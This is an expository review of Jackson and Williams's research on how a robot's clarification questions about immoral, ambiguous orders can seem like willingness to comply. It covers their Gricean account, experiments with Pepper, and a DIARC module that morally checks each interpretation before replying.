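# Jackson and Williams on morally sensitive robot clarification requests

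## Why a robot's question can sound like consent

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2022) is a research paper on human-robot interaction by Ryan Blake Jackson, then a doctoral student in computer science at the Colorado School of Mines, and Tom Williams, Jackson's thesis adviser. It examines how a robot should respond to spoken orders that are both ambiguous and immoral. When an order has several possible meanings, a robot can make a clarification request, which asks the speaker which one they intended, such as which cup they want. Jackson and Williams argue that asking this kind of question about an immoral order makes the robot seem willing to obey, even when its own rules would stop it, and makes people more tolerant of the immoral act. They propose that the robot test each possible meaning against its moral rules before it replies.

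Jackson and Williams (2020) posted a version of the paper to the preprint server arXiv in July 2020, and a version for *Advances in Cognitive Systems* dates from the same year. *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published the journal article in February 2022, and the work is also chapter 4 of Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022). The algorithm stayed the same throughout, but some of the wording changed. In 2020 they wrote that people perceive robots as social and moral "agents". By 2022 they had changed the word to "actors", perhaps to avoid the philosophical dispute over whether a machine can be a moral agent.

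### The question comes before the moral check

In the paper's example, a person tells a robot, "I'd like you to punch the student." The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. The person picks Alice, and the robot answers that it cannot punch Alice because doing so is forbidden.

The robot's moral rules work and nobody gets hurt, but its first reply is a problem. "The student" is a case of referential ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which object or person a phrase picks out. Robots that can handle such phrases usually process an order in a fixed sequence. The software parses the sentence, then tries to match each phrase to a particular thing or person. If a phrase fits two candidates, the robot immediately asks which one is meant. The order reaches the software that holds the moral rules only when a single reading remains. So when the robot offers a choice between Alice and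 Bob, it has not yet checked whether it is allowed to punch anyone. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, describe the question as a special mechanism inside the language software. The system has no action under consideration yet, so an ethical reasoning component has nothing to evaluate.

Designers had a decent reason to build robots this way. Jackson and Williams explain in their 2019 conference paper, *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, that when there are two cups on the table, asking a question takes little effort, while fetching the wrong cup means undoing a physical mistake. Asking early also saves computation. Designers had mostly tried their robots on harmless errands, where the order of the steps makes no difference to anyone.

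The later refusal does not fully repair the damage. The robot refuses only to punch Alice, though its question also presented punching Bob as a possibility. Its reason, "because it is forbidden", might cover punching in general, but a listener could just as easily think it applies only to Alice.

The fault can arise only in a robot that has moral rules and can ask clarifying questions. Jackson and Williams knew of only one software architecture that supported both, DIARC (Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection), the modular system in which they later built their remedy. The question would not mislead anyone if the robot had no moral rules, because that robot might really throw the punch.

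### Why asking suggests that the answer matters

The listener picks up an implicature from the question, something a remark conveys without stating it. The term comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In the opening example of his *Logic and Conversation* (1975), someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The reply implies something it doesn't state, perhaps that the friend is the kind of person to be tempted by the money.

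Grice's explanation is that conversation is cooperative. People expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires at that point, an expectation he called the cooperative principle. Two of the maxims he placed under it matter here. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, and the maxim of relation is "Be relevant." When a remark looks out of place, listeners usually assume that the speaker is still cooperating and look for a further assumption that would make the remark fit. That further assumption is the implicature.

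Jackson and Williams apply both maxims to requests for information as well as to statements. Suppose the robot asks "Alice or Bob?" but would refuse to punch either student. The answer cannot change what happens next, so the robot is asking for more information than the exchange needs, which breaks the maxim of quantity, and for information irrelevant to the next step, which breaks the maxim of relation. A listener who takes the robot to be cooperating will instead assume that the answer matters, which is possible only if the robot would punch at least one of the students.

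Two further points in Grice's text fit the case rather well. Grice had doubts about the part of the quantity maxim that forbids saying too much, since the relevance maxim might already cover it, but he noted that surplus information can mislead hearers into thinking it was given for a particular reason. He also distinguished open breaches of a maxim from quiet ones, which he said are liable to mislead. The robot's breach is about as quiet as possible, since nothing in its software represents the question as out of place.

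Jackson and Williams offer the Gricean account only as "one potential framework", and they had used a different one earlier. Their 2018 paper with Lockshin started from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that every act of speech carries a claim to be truthful about the speaker's intentions. By that standard, "the red mug or the blue mug?" is truthful only if the robot intends to bring one of the mugs, but the robot is only trying to finish processing the sentence. Theories built on Grice's principle also have known problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists overgeneration (they predict implicatures that nobody draws) and a failure to determine which implicature a remark carries. The experiments below test whether the impression arises and whether it changes people's own judgment of the act. They do not compare Grice's account with Habermas's or any other.

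### Three experiments

Jackson and Williams reason that a robot's question could change a person's own moral judgment because communities maintain moral norms by following and enforcing them, and people treat talking robots somewhat like members of the community. A robot that seems willing to break a norm might then weaken it, much as a person would. Williams had made a similar argument in a late-breaking report at the 2018 ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction, and Williams (2018) gave preliminary results at a workshop there. Three fuller studies followed, all with American participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

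In the first study, Williams and colleagues had 47 people read a description asking them to imagine a robot that had "recently undergone some rudimentary ethical training" and stood in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, whether the robot would believe it permissible, and whether the robot would comply if they told it to. They then read an exchange in which they were to imagine saying "Destroy the computer" and hearing the robot ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right, and answered the same questions again.

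All three ratings rose. People's estimate of the robot's view went from 3.13 to 4.62, crossing the midpoint of 4, so the average reader now thought the robot would find the destruction more permissible than not. Readers had leaned slightly towards expecting the robot to obey even before it asked anything, and predicted compliance rose from 4.15 to 5.17. Their own rating of the act went from 2.38 to 3.83. This report calls that last rise norm weakening, meaning that people judge a forbidden act more permissible after hearing the robot's question about it. The new average was still below the midpoint, so on the whole readers still thought that destroying the computer was wrong, but they held that view with much less conviction and their answers varied more.

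Williams and colleagues reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, and so did the later studies. A Bayes factor states how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under a rival:

Bayes factor = P(data | hypothesis) / P(data | rival)

Multiplying the odds someone gave a hypothesis beforehand by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should give it now. With a Bayes factor of 107, someone who began at even odds should end at 107 to 1, or about 99% confidence, while a sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against should end at roughly even odds. By convention, researchers call anything above 100 "decisive" or "extreme" evidence. A Bayes factor compares only the two hypotheses that went into it and does not measure the size of an effect. In the first study, the hypothesis was that ratings rose and the rival was that they stayed level or fell. The Bayes factors were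 1,069 for people's own view, 1,319 for the robot's supposed view and 1,099 for predicted compliance. They held up when the researchers varied their starting assumptions about the size of the effect, which matter more in a small sample like this one of 47 people.

The ratings rose in the first study, but the cause was unclear because there was no control group. Every reader saw the immoral exchange and answered the same questions twice within about four minutes. Any clarification request might make a robot seem more compliant, or readers might have taken the repeated questions as a hint that their answers should change. To address both possibilities, Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, split 60 new readers into two groups. One group of 31 read the "destroy" exchange. The other 29 read a harmless version in which the order was "Inspect the computer"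 and the robot asked which one it should inspect. Both groups rated the permissibility of *destroying* a computer before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much each group's ratings had changed.

The ratings rose much further in the "destroy" group, with a Bayes factor of about 9,398 for the robot's supposed view and about 107 for people's own view. In a second analysis, which adjusted for each person's first answer, taking account of the group made the data about 1,572 times more probable for the robot's view and about 31.5 times more probable for people's own. One would expect this difference, because people who hear a robot ask which computer to destroy can easily conclude that it sees nothing wrong with the act, but would less readily change their own minds about it. The evidence that their own views changed was still strong, though less extreme.

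The first two studies used written descriptions of a robot. The third, which Jackson and Williams presented at the 2019 conference on human-robot interaction, used videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. In a fifteen-second opening scene, a person wished Pepper good morning and asked whether a colleague's experiment was still running. Pepper said that it had been running all night and pointed to the computer. This scene showed viewers that the computers mattered. After a first round of ratings, 29 people watched the person ask Pepper to inspect the computer, and another 29 watched the person ask Pepper to knock it over. In both versions, Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right.

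The result held, with Bayes factors of 331 for the robot's supposed view and 310 for people's own view. This time Jackson and Williams also estimated the size of the effect, which was about one standard deviation for both questions. If the changes in rating follow a bell curve, the average person in the "knock over" group moved further than about 85% of the people who saw the harmless version. With 29 people in each group, the uncertainty is wide. For people's own view, the 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) runs from about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still not trivial, to about 1.6.

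The third study also had participants watch somebody else give the order, whereas earlier participants had imagined giving it themselves. Jackson and Williams compared the immoral-order groups from the two kinds of study and got a Bayes factor of 0.3 for a difference, which means that the data were about three times more probable if there was none. They cautiously take this as a sign that bystanders may be as open to the effect as the person talking to the robot. A ratio of three is weak evidence, and they say the point needs further research.

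### What else could have moved the ratings

In the 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams acknowledge that their design leaves open two other explanations for the shift. The human's order might have caused it, rather than the robot's question, or repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer might have made it seem less outlandish. The "inspect" group doesn't rule out either explanation, because the people in it never heard anyone tell a robot to knock over a computer, so the two groups differed in both the order and the question.

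The most serious gap in the three studies seems to be that the human's order may itself have changed viewers' judgments. If a colleague in a laboratory calmly tells a robot to knock over a computer, a viewer might reasonably suppose that the computer is broken, or that there is some other good reason. In the thesis, Jackson concedes that the person in the video seemed polite and reasonable in every other respect, so viewers may have trusted them. Jackson replies that viewers firmly rated the act as impermissible in the first round, with average ratings of their own view between about 1.8 and 2.6. But they gave those ratings before they heard the order, so the ratings don't measure its effect. Jackson suggests that a better test would take the first ratings after the human has spoken and before the robot answers. The 2022 experiment addresses the problem differently, by keeping the human's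 order fixed and changing only the robot's reply.

It is also unclear what "weaker" means, because Jackson and Williams do not know what people inferred from the exchange. Viewers may have concluded that damaging important equipment is acceptable. They may instead have concluded that the robot knew the computers were not important, or that its maker had a good reason for letting it knock things over. In the last two cases, only the viewer's beliefs about the facts have changed, not their norm, but the ratings look the same. Jackson and Williams usually include an important qualification, writing that the robot's question weakens the norm "within the current context".

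All three studies relied on survey answers given at most a few minutes after the exchange. Participants had no chance to damage a computer or to stop a robot from damaging one, and they were not surveyed again later. Jackson and Williams say that the effect would be much more concerning if it changed behaviour. They leave open whether it lasts beyond the experiment and whether a voice assistant without a body would produce it too. Researchers working on other kinds of dialogue system have still taken up the warning. *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (2024), a paper on when a system should ask about its instructions, cites the 2018 and 2019 results among its ethical considerations.

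A related study offers some evidence about how long such effects last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong discuss short accounts of wrongdoing with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings of immorality on a nine-point scale fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards, and were 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 who returned. Ratings after neutral chats did not change significantly. A machine can therefore shift moral ratings for at least two weeks. But that chatbot was built to persuade and had a whole conversation to do it, whereas Pepper asked a single question and argued for nothing, so the result is only weak evidence of how long the robot's effect would last.

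## How the robot checks each meaning before it replies

Jackson and Williams fix the problem by having the robot make its moral check before it asks the speaker what they meant. When an order is ambiguous, the robot first works out what obeying each interpretation would involve, where an interpretation ties every phrase in the order to a particular object or person. The robot then offers the speaker only the interpretations it could accept. Jackson and Williams built this procedure into DIARC as a new module, and how it works depends largely on its place among DIARC's other components.

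### From speech to a list of candidate actions

DIARC processes an order in stages, with a separate component for each. A speech recogniser called Sphinx-4 turns the sound into text. Jackson and Williams chose it because it is open source and convenient, but any recogniser that produces text would work. A parser then converts the text into formal logic word by word, using a dictionary that lists how each word can combine with its neighbours and what it adds to the meaning. The parser also marks which parts of the sentence refer to things in the world.

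The next component handles indirect requests. "Can you get the ball?" looks like a yes-or-no question about the robot's abilities, but people who say it usually want the ball. A set of rules links types of sentence, in particular situations, to what the speaker probably intends. An order such as "Could you please point to the box?" takes this logical form:

want(human, did(self, pointTo(X)))

The human wants the robot to point to X, where X stands for a box the robot has not yet identified.

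DIARC fills in the blank through reference resolution, using an algorithm called POWER (Probabilistic Open-World Entity Resolution). POWER searches through the possible ways of matching phrases to things, updating the probability of each match as it goes and abandoning any line of search whose probability falls below a threshold. It gets its knowledge from "consultants", separate stores of information about different kinds of thing. A vision consultant holds what the robot has seen, such as the colours and types of objects, and an agent consultant holds information about people. Each consultant can list candidates and estimate how likely a candidate is to have some property, such as being red. POWER can also create a placeholder for something the robot has never encountered and attach it to the real object later.

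If only one match remains, the order goes to the goal manager, which plans actions and checks them against forbidden actions and states. If two boxes fit equally well, the older version of DIARC would ask at this point, "Do you mean the red box or the green box?"

At this point, the new module takes the list of matches and sends each one to the goal manager for a trial run before the robot says anything. The module outputs a logical formula, which DIARC turns into speech by running the language stages more or less in reverse.

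### A trial run for each interpretation

The paper sets out the procedure as Algorithm 1, which takes as inputs the speaker, *s*, and a set *I* of at least two interpretations. For the pointing example, *I* would contain did(self, pointTo(box1)) and did(self, pointTo(box2)). These omit the "human wants" part because only the action needs a moral check.

For each interpretation, the goal manager makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge and the state of the world, in which it can try out actions without moving the robot. It then searches for an action or sequence of actions that would achieve what the human asked for. It can do this because DIARC stores every action with its preconditions (what must be true before it starts), the conditions that must hold while it runs, and its effects.

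Each action has to pass two tests. The robot's rules must not forbid the action or any state it would produce, and all of the action's preconditions must be true as far as the robot can tell. If the action passes, the goal manager assumes it succeeds and has its listed effects.

Jackson and Williams describe this check as a simulation of causal reasoning rather than of physics, a detail they had not spelled out in the 2020 preprint. The goal manager does not calculate whether the gripper will slip or the robot will fall over. If nobody has listed "the vase might break" as an effect of picking up a vase, the check will miss that danger, so a programmer has to directly forbid picking up the vase. Some problems will appear only once the robot is moving. If it meets an unforeseen forbidden action or state partway through a task, it stops.

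An interpretation is permissible if it requires no action or state that the rules forbid. It is feasible if the robot can achieve it, given what it knows how to do and the current state of the world. The algorithm puts interpretations that are both permissible and feasible into a list called *A*. It puts the others into a second list and records why each one failed. The rules might forbid the action itself or a state that the plan requires, the robot might not know how to do it, or a precondition might not hold. The robot's reply then depends on how many interpretations are in *A*:

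| Interpretations in *A* | What the robot says | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Why it cannot carry out each interpretation | Waits |
| One | That it assumes the speaker meant this one | Starts the action |
| Two or more | A question that offers only these | Waits for an answer |

When *A* is empty, the robot gives an explanation instead of asking a question. Jackson and Williams count this explanation as an implicit clarification request because it invites the person to say something else without suggesting that the robot would do anything forbidden.

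The feasibility test also applies to requests that raise no moral problem. If a robot can reach only one of two boxes, it doesn't need to ask which box the person wants. Jackson and Williams expect this to speed up ordinary tasks and make robots seem more competent.

### Two notebooks, two vases and a mug

Jackson and Williams demonstrated the procedure with a simulated robot. The scene contains a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug, and none of them stands out. The robot can get or destroy objects, but its rules forbid destroying anything. They also forbid the state of having got the fragile vase, perhaps because the robot might break it.

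There is only one mug, so orders about the mug never reach the new module. The robot answers "Get the mug" with "Okay" and refuses an order to destroy it. "Get the notebook" could mean either of two notebooks, so that order goes to the module. Both meanings pass the trial run, and the robot asks whether the person wants the green notebook or the red one, much as it would have before the module was added.

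The old system would have responded to "Destroy the notebook" by asking which notebook to destroy. In the new version, both interpretations fail the check, so the robot says, "I believe that I cannot destroy the green notebook because destroy is forbidden action", gives the same reason for the red one, and then waits. It gives an equivalent answer to "Destroy the vase".

From the wording alone, "Get the vase" is equally likely to mean the plastic vase or the fragile one, but only the first meaning is acceptable. The robot replies, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase." It adds that it cannot get the fragile vase "because it requires a forbidden state", and starts to fetch the plastic one.

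This last reply includes a sentence that Algorithm 1 does not provide for. In the pseudocode, a robot with one acceptable interpretation announces its assumption and starts the action, without using its reasons for rejecting the others. The extra sentence matters because it is the only part of the reply that makes the robot's refusal explicit, but a programmer who followed the pseudocode exactly would leave it out.

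No order in the demonstration leaves the robot with two acceptable interpretations and one forbidden one, so this example is invented. Someone says "Get the vase" in a scene with a blue plastic vase, a white plastic vase and the fragile vase. The goal manager does a trial run of each interpretation, and only the two involving plastic vases pass. The robot then asks whether the person wants the blue vase or the white one, without mentioning the fragile vase.

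The robot deliberately doesn't mention the fragile vase, because offering it could make the robot seem willing to fetch it. But a person who wanted that vase gets a question that leaves it out without explaining why. They might reasonably conclude that the robot hasn't seen it. The algorithm has already recorded the reason for the rejection, so adding a sentence like the one in the two-vase reply would be easy.

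### Should the robot act on its best guess?

The most debatable design choice is that the robot acts on the only acceptable interpretation without waiting for confirmation. Jackson and Williams considered having it ask "Do you want me to get the plastic vase?" and wait for an answer. They decided against this because it would make the robot slower and more tiresome for people acting in good faith, who probably meant the plastic vase anyway. They accept that confirmation may be better where a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences.

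Confirming more often may still be worthwhile, since answering a short question usually takes less effort than undoing a mistake. Whether it is depends largely on how often people actually mean the permissible object.

Later experiments suggest that norms are a useful but unreliable clue to what people mean. Abrams and Scheutz (2022), in *Social Norms Guide Reference Resolution*, found that social norms influence which object people take an ambiguous phrase to mean. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, give some idea of how strong this influence is. They had 210 people read short scenes, such as one in which someone cooking tells a robot "hand me the spatula" when there are both clean and dirty spatulas. Participants ticked the object or objects they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept only 51 of their 120 scenes, those in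 which the object favoured by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most.

Even in these scenes, participants picked that object alone in only 31% to 65% of answers, depending on the norm. They picked it along with something else in another 24% to 44%, and left it out of the rest. Most of the norms concerned dirty dishes and tidying rather than serious harm, and participants were interpreting someone else's order rather than giving their own. The figures are therefore only indirect evidence about the vase. They still suggest that a robot would be wrong fairly often if it always assumed the norm-abiding reading.

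The vase example has a further problem, because a norm can guide what a speaker means only if the speaker knows about it. Most people know that cooks want clean spatulas, but the rule about the fragile vase may exist only because this robot is clumsy. A visitor who has never heard of the rule is as likely to want one vase as the other, so the robot's assumption will be wrong about half the time. The mistake does little harm here, since the robot announces what it is about to do and the visitor can object. I would not want the same policy in a robot that handles medicines, and Jackson and Williams allow that exception.

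Acting on the assumption also means presuming good faith. Jackson and Williams concede that this is not always justified, since researchers have seen even children abuse robots unprompted. They argue that the presumption cannot lead the robot to obey a forbidden order, because the action has already passed the moral check. This holds as long as the rules cover the harm. The trial run tests an action and its listed effects, not the person's purpose, so a malicious order that breaks no rule will still pass, as it would if it were unambiguous.

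The robot may also be wrong because it has missed something. If the person means a third vase that the robot cannot see, the robot will fetch the plastic vase instead. Jackson and Williams do not find this very worrying, because the action is permissible and the robot would have done the same thing if the fragile vase had not been there. Their view seems right, since the error comes from the robot's limited view of the room and not from the new procedure.

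### Orders with too many meanings, and other kinds of ambiguity

The procedure works best when an order has only a few interpretations. Jackson and Williams give the example "Take the thing to the place", which might have thousands in a complex environment. Each object can be paired with each place, so 40 movable objects and 25 places make 1,000 combinations. Simulating them all could take too much computation, and a question that listed them would be too long for anyone to listen to.

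Jackson and Williams consider several ways around this problem. The robot could simply ask the person to be more specific, but the person presumably thought the order was clear and would not learn what went wrong. It could name two or three of the most likely interpretations, after checking that they are permissible, and add "or did you mean something else?" Or it could identify the unclear phrases by saying that it does not know what "the thing" and "the place" mean, which requires no simulation.

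But skipping the simulation could bring back the original fault. If someone says "Destroy the thing" and the robot replies that it doesn't know what "the thing" means, a listener may again assume that whether it will obey depends on the answer. The robot would at least need to check first whether its rules forbid the action for every object, as they do for destroying things in the demonstration.

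Another difficulty arises when an order has one acceptable interpretation and tens of forbidden ones. Algorithm 1 treats this like the case of the two vases, and the robot acts on the acceptable one. If there are 20 forbidden interpretations and all 21 are equally likely at the outset, the acceptable one starts with a probability of about 5%, compared with 50% for the plastic vase. Jackson and Williams agree that it makes less sense here to assume the speaker meant the acceptable one. POWER has already estimated how probable each match is, but Algorithm 1 only counts the interpretations that pass. A version that used the probabilities could ask for confirmation whenever the remaining interpretation was unlikely. The procedure also has no robust way to handle a phrase that fits nothing the robot knows of.

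The module deals only with referential ambiguity, but orders can be ambiguous in other ways. A speech recogniser may confuse "brake" with "break". "Can you punch Shaun?" might be a question about the robot's abilities or a request to punch Shaun. Jackson and Williams say their approach would handle such cases automatically if the earlier components passed on several plausible hypotheses. If a component passes on only its best guess, the alternatives never reach the moral check.

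### DIARC since 2022

In 2022, Jackson and Williams described DIARC as the only architecture they knew of with both abilities, but that may no longer be true. Abrams and colleagues mention robot systems from 2023 and 2024 that use large language models to work out which object or command a person means.

DIARC has also changed. *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution* (Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, 2024) presents a proof of concept in which a robot uses norms to decide what a phrase refers to, whereas Algorithm 1 applies them only after reference resolution has produced its candidates. *The TRADE Middleware for Advanced Robotic Architectures* (Scheutz, 2025) describes TRADE, which extends an older system and now connects DIARC's components. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) linked DIARC to OpenVLA, a neural network that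 turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, simple classifiers extracted facts such as "the bowl is on the plate" from the network's internal activity and passed them to DIARC, which could then keep track of the task.

Language models can now operate DIARC, and this is the change that matters most for clarification requests. In *Bridging Cognitive Robotics and Generative AI Protocols*, Scheutz and Krause offer DIARC's actions as tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. To pick up a bottle, the model calls findObject with a description of the object, gets back an identifier, and passes it to pickUp. DIARC checks the preconditions of picking up the object before the robot moves, and a monitoring component can veto actions that break a rule.

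This two-step arrangement puts reference resolution before the check on the action, as the old pipeline did. The findObject call contains only a description such as "bottle", not what the robot will do with the object. If two bottles fit, the language model may ask the user which one to smash before DIARC has an action to check, and only the model's own training might stop it from asking. Jackson suspected in the thesis that other parts of dialogue systems could bypass moral reasoning in similar ways. One remedy would be to send the intended action with the description, so DIARC could test each candidate before the model asks anything.

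## What happened when people watched the new reply

Jackson and Williams also tested whether the new reply changes what people think. They showed participants a robot that receives an immoral, ambiguous request and responds with either the old reply or the new one. The robot was Pepper again, this time in an office with a person who wants extra money.

### The same request with two replies

The person comes in, wishes Pepper good morning and asks whether anybody else has arrived, and Pepper says no. The person sits down at a desk, decides that the only one working today deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to "go steal the cash box". There is a green cash box and a red one, so the request is ambiguous.

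In one video, Pepper asks which of the two boxes the person wants it to steal. In the other, it refuses to steal the green one "because 'steal' is forbidden action", and then says the same about the red one. Both videos end after Pepper's reply. The scene followed a script, but the two replies were exactly what the old software and the new module generate.

Jackson and Williams recruited 81 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and paid them 51 cents each. Each participant watched only one video. At the end, they had to identify the robot they had seen from pictures of four robots. One person chose wrongly, which left 80 for the analysis, 54 men and 26 women, with an average age of about 38.

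Participants first rated Pepper's intelligence on part of the Godspeed scale, a standard questionnaire about how people perceive robots. They then rated whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to comply with the request, whether the robot would believe so, and finally how appropriate its response was. They gave all their answers on sliders. The table shows what Jackson and Williams predicted and how strongly the data favoured each prediction over the hypothesis that the reply made no difference.

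| What participants rated | Predicted effect of the new reply | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's intelligence | Higher | 797.6 |
| Their own view of whether complying is permissible | Lower | 18.7 |
| The robot's supposed view of the same question | Lower | 12,924.4 |
| How appropriate the response was | Higher | 7,691.4 |

### The weakest result concerns people's own judgment

All four predictions held, but the evidence is much weaker for participants' own view, the only one of the four measures relevant to norm weakening. The Bayes factor for that measure was 18.7, which would still move someone from even odds to about 95% confidence.

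That figure depends partly on the choice of test. In their 2019 study, Jackson and Williams used two-tailed tests, which allow for an effect in either direction, because they thought it important to detect a surprising result. In 2022 they used one-tailed tests, which consider only the predicted direction. When the data fall in that direction, a one-tailed test gives a Bayes factor up to twice as large. A two-tailed test would therefore have given about 9 for participants' own view, enough to move someone from even odds to roughly 90% confidence. The other three results would still be above 100.

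The size of the effects is harder to judge because the paper shows the group averages only in charts, and its text gives no effect sizes. It is unclear from the text whether people who heard the question thought the theft was acceptable or only slightly less wrong.

The Bayes factors allow a rough estimate of the size of the differences. If each group had 40 people and the analysis used the same starting assumptions as in 2019, the groups differed by about 1.1 standard deviations on the view they attributed to the robot and about two-thirds of a standard deviation on their own view. The second difference is smaller but still sizable, and the huge gap between the two Bayes factors makes the results look more different than they are. With so few people, though, the true difference in participants' own view could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations.

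Some of the difference in perceived intelligence may reflect moral disapproval. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) page lists the five word pairs that the questionnaire uses to measure perceived intelligence. Three of them, such as "ignorant/knowledgeable", concern ability or knowledge. The other two are "irresponsible/responsible" and "foolish/sensible", and a robot that seems ready to steal could score badly on both even if people think it is clever.

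### What the shared request rules out

In the 2019 study, the two groups heard different orders. This experiment improves on that design because both groups heard the same person make the same request in the same words, so the request alone cannot explain why their answers differed.

The experiment also counts against the other explanation Jackson and Williams had left open, that repeated exposure to an outlandish idea makes it seem more acceptable. Pepper says "steal" twice when it asks its question and four times when it refuses. If simply hearing about theft made people more tolerant of it, those who heard the refusal should have been more tolerant than those who heard the question, but they were less tolerant.

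The choice of wrongdoing also helps, because it is much harder to imagine an innocent reason for stealing a cash box when nobody else is in the office than for knocking over a computer.

### A difference without a starting point

Participants gave no ratings before the video, and no group saw the robot reply neutrally or not at all. The experiment therefore shows that the two replies led to different judgments, but not which reply changed people's judgments or in which direction. The invented averages below illustrate the problem on a scale from 0 (impermissible) to 100 (permissible).

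| What might have happened | Before the video | After the question | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal strengthens the norm | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| The question weakens the norm | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| The norm ends up weaker in both groups | 25 | 50 | 35 |

The refusal group's average is 15 points lower in every row, and the experiment could detect only that difference. Jackson and Williams conclude that their approach "successfully reinforced the norm of not stealing or at least avoided weakening that norm". By writing "or at least", they concede that they cannot tell the first row from the second. Even the weaker claim goes slightly too far, because the third row is also possible. The person's casual request might have made everyone more tolerant of the theft, and the refusal might have only partly reversed that effect.

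The first row also does not fully rule out the earlier doubt about the 2019 study. The order to knock over the computer might have raised the ratings in that study, and the refusal might have lowered them in this one, with the robot's question having no effect in either. That explanation requires two separate effects, whereas both results could be explained by the question weakening the norm. The simpler explanation seems more likely, but the two studies do not prove it. Showing a third group a video that stops after the request, before Pepper replies, could settle the matter.

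### The robot had just stated the rule

The largest Bayes factor in the study is for the least surprising result. Participants who saw the new reply heard Pepper say twice that stealing is forbidden, and a few questions later they rated whether Pepper would think it permissible to comply. A low rating shows little more than that they had listened. The result confirms that participants understood the clumsy sentence, which a designer would want to know, but they would probably have understood almost any clear refusal.

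The robot's statement may also have affected participants' ratings of their own view without changing what they thought about theft. In 2019, the question was whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over a computer, but in 2022 it was whether it would be permissible for the robot *to comply with the person's request*. Someone who has just learned that Pepper has a rule against stealing could reasonably think it worse for Pepper to comply, because Pepper would be breaking its own rule as well as taking the money.

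Jackson and Williams seem to have become more careful about the distinction between moral norms and their application. Their preprint described the danger as unintentional influence on "human moral norms". The journal article refers to people's *application* of moral norms, which is closer to what a rating of one robot in one office can measure.

### The conversation stops before the old robot refuses

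Participants compared a finished exchange with an unfinished one. By the end of its video, the new robot has refused, but the old robot has only asked its question. If the conversation had continued, the person would have chosen a box and the old robot would have refused to steal it.

The preprint did not discuss this problem, but the journal article does. Jackson and Williams accept that the two missing steps might narrow the differences between the groups. They doubt the differences would disappear, because the person would still have been misled for a moment, and because refusing to steal one cash box does not imply refusing to steal the other. They add that the new method would be worth having even if the differences vanished, since it reaches the same point two steps sooner. They expect this to make the robot seem more intelligent and less frustrating, and say this would be easy to test.

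Jackson and Williams's argument about the second cash box is weaker than it looks. When someone unambiguously orders the robot in their demonstration to destroy a mug, it answers that it cannot "because destroy is forbidden action". The robot would presumably refuse to steal the green box in the same way, and the listener would learn that the rules forbid stealing in general. Few people would then still think the robot was willing to take the red one, so the difference in the view they attribute to the robot might shrink a good deal.

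The effect on people's own view is less clear, since an impression can persist after it is corrected. In real conversations, some people would also hear only the question, such as a bystander who walked out of earshot. Still, a robot with the old software would normally go on to refuse, so the full exchange is the fairer comparison for anyone deciding whether to install the new module.

### What participants did not see

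Participants saw only one of the module's three kinds of reply, the one it gives when the rules forbid every interpretation. The other two appeared only in the simulated demonstration with the vases and notebooks, which had no participants, so nobody has rated the robot that announces an assumption and starts fetching the plastic vase. People might find it efficient, as Jackson and Williams hope, or presumptuous. The experiment also did not test whether a question that leaves out the forbidden options avoids giving the wrong impression, or whether checking feasibility makes a robot seem more competent.

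In the cash-box scene, the module's ability to sort interpretations didn't affect the outcome, because both interpretations failed for the same reason. A much simpler program could have refused just as well by looking up "steal" in a list of forbidden actions before asking anything. The experiment supports making the moral check before asking the question, but it offers no evidence that checking each interpretation separately works better with people than a cruder check.

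Participants also watched someone else make the request. Jackson and Williams say they could not ethically require people to ask a robot for something they believed to be immoral. In the preprint they gave this as their only reason for using videos, but in the journal article they called it one of several. The concern is fair, but it does not rule out a live study, since an actor could make the request while participants sat in the same room. In 2019, Jackson and Williams had suggested bringing people and robots together for open-ended interviews to find out what people infer from the robot's question.

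Watching the exchange rather than taking part in it probably affected participants' ratings of appropriateness the most. They hadn't made the request, so they lost nothing when the robot refused it, and they could easily approve of a robot that turned down a thief. The person at the desk might have rated the refusal differently.

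## What the robot should say when it refuses

When the rules forbid every interpretation of an order, the new module replaces the robot's question with a command rejection, a spoken refusal to obey. People in the cash-box experiment preferred that reply to a misleading question, but it was long and clumsy, and the experiment didn't test whether it would offend the person who gave the order.

A robot's refusal can change what people do. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people told a small humanoid robot, Nao, to knock over towers of drink cans, including one it had just finished building. The robot protested when they chose that tower. Nearly everyone who had other towers left switched to one of those, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. A hidden experimenter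 controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions and not the robot's moral reasoning.

### How harsh should a refusal be?

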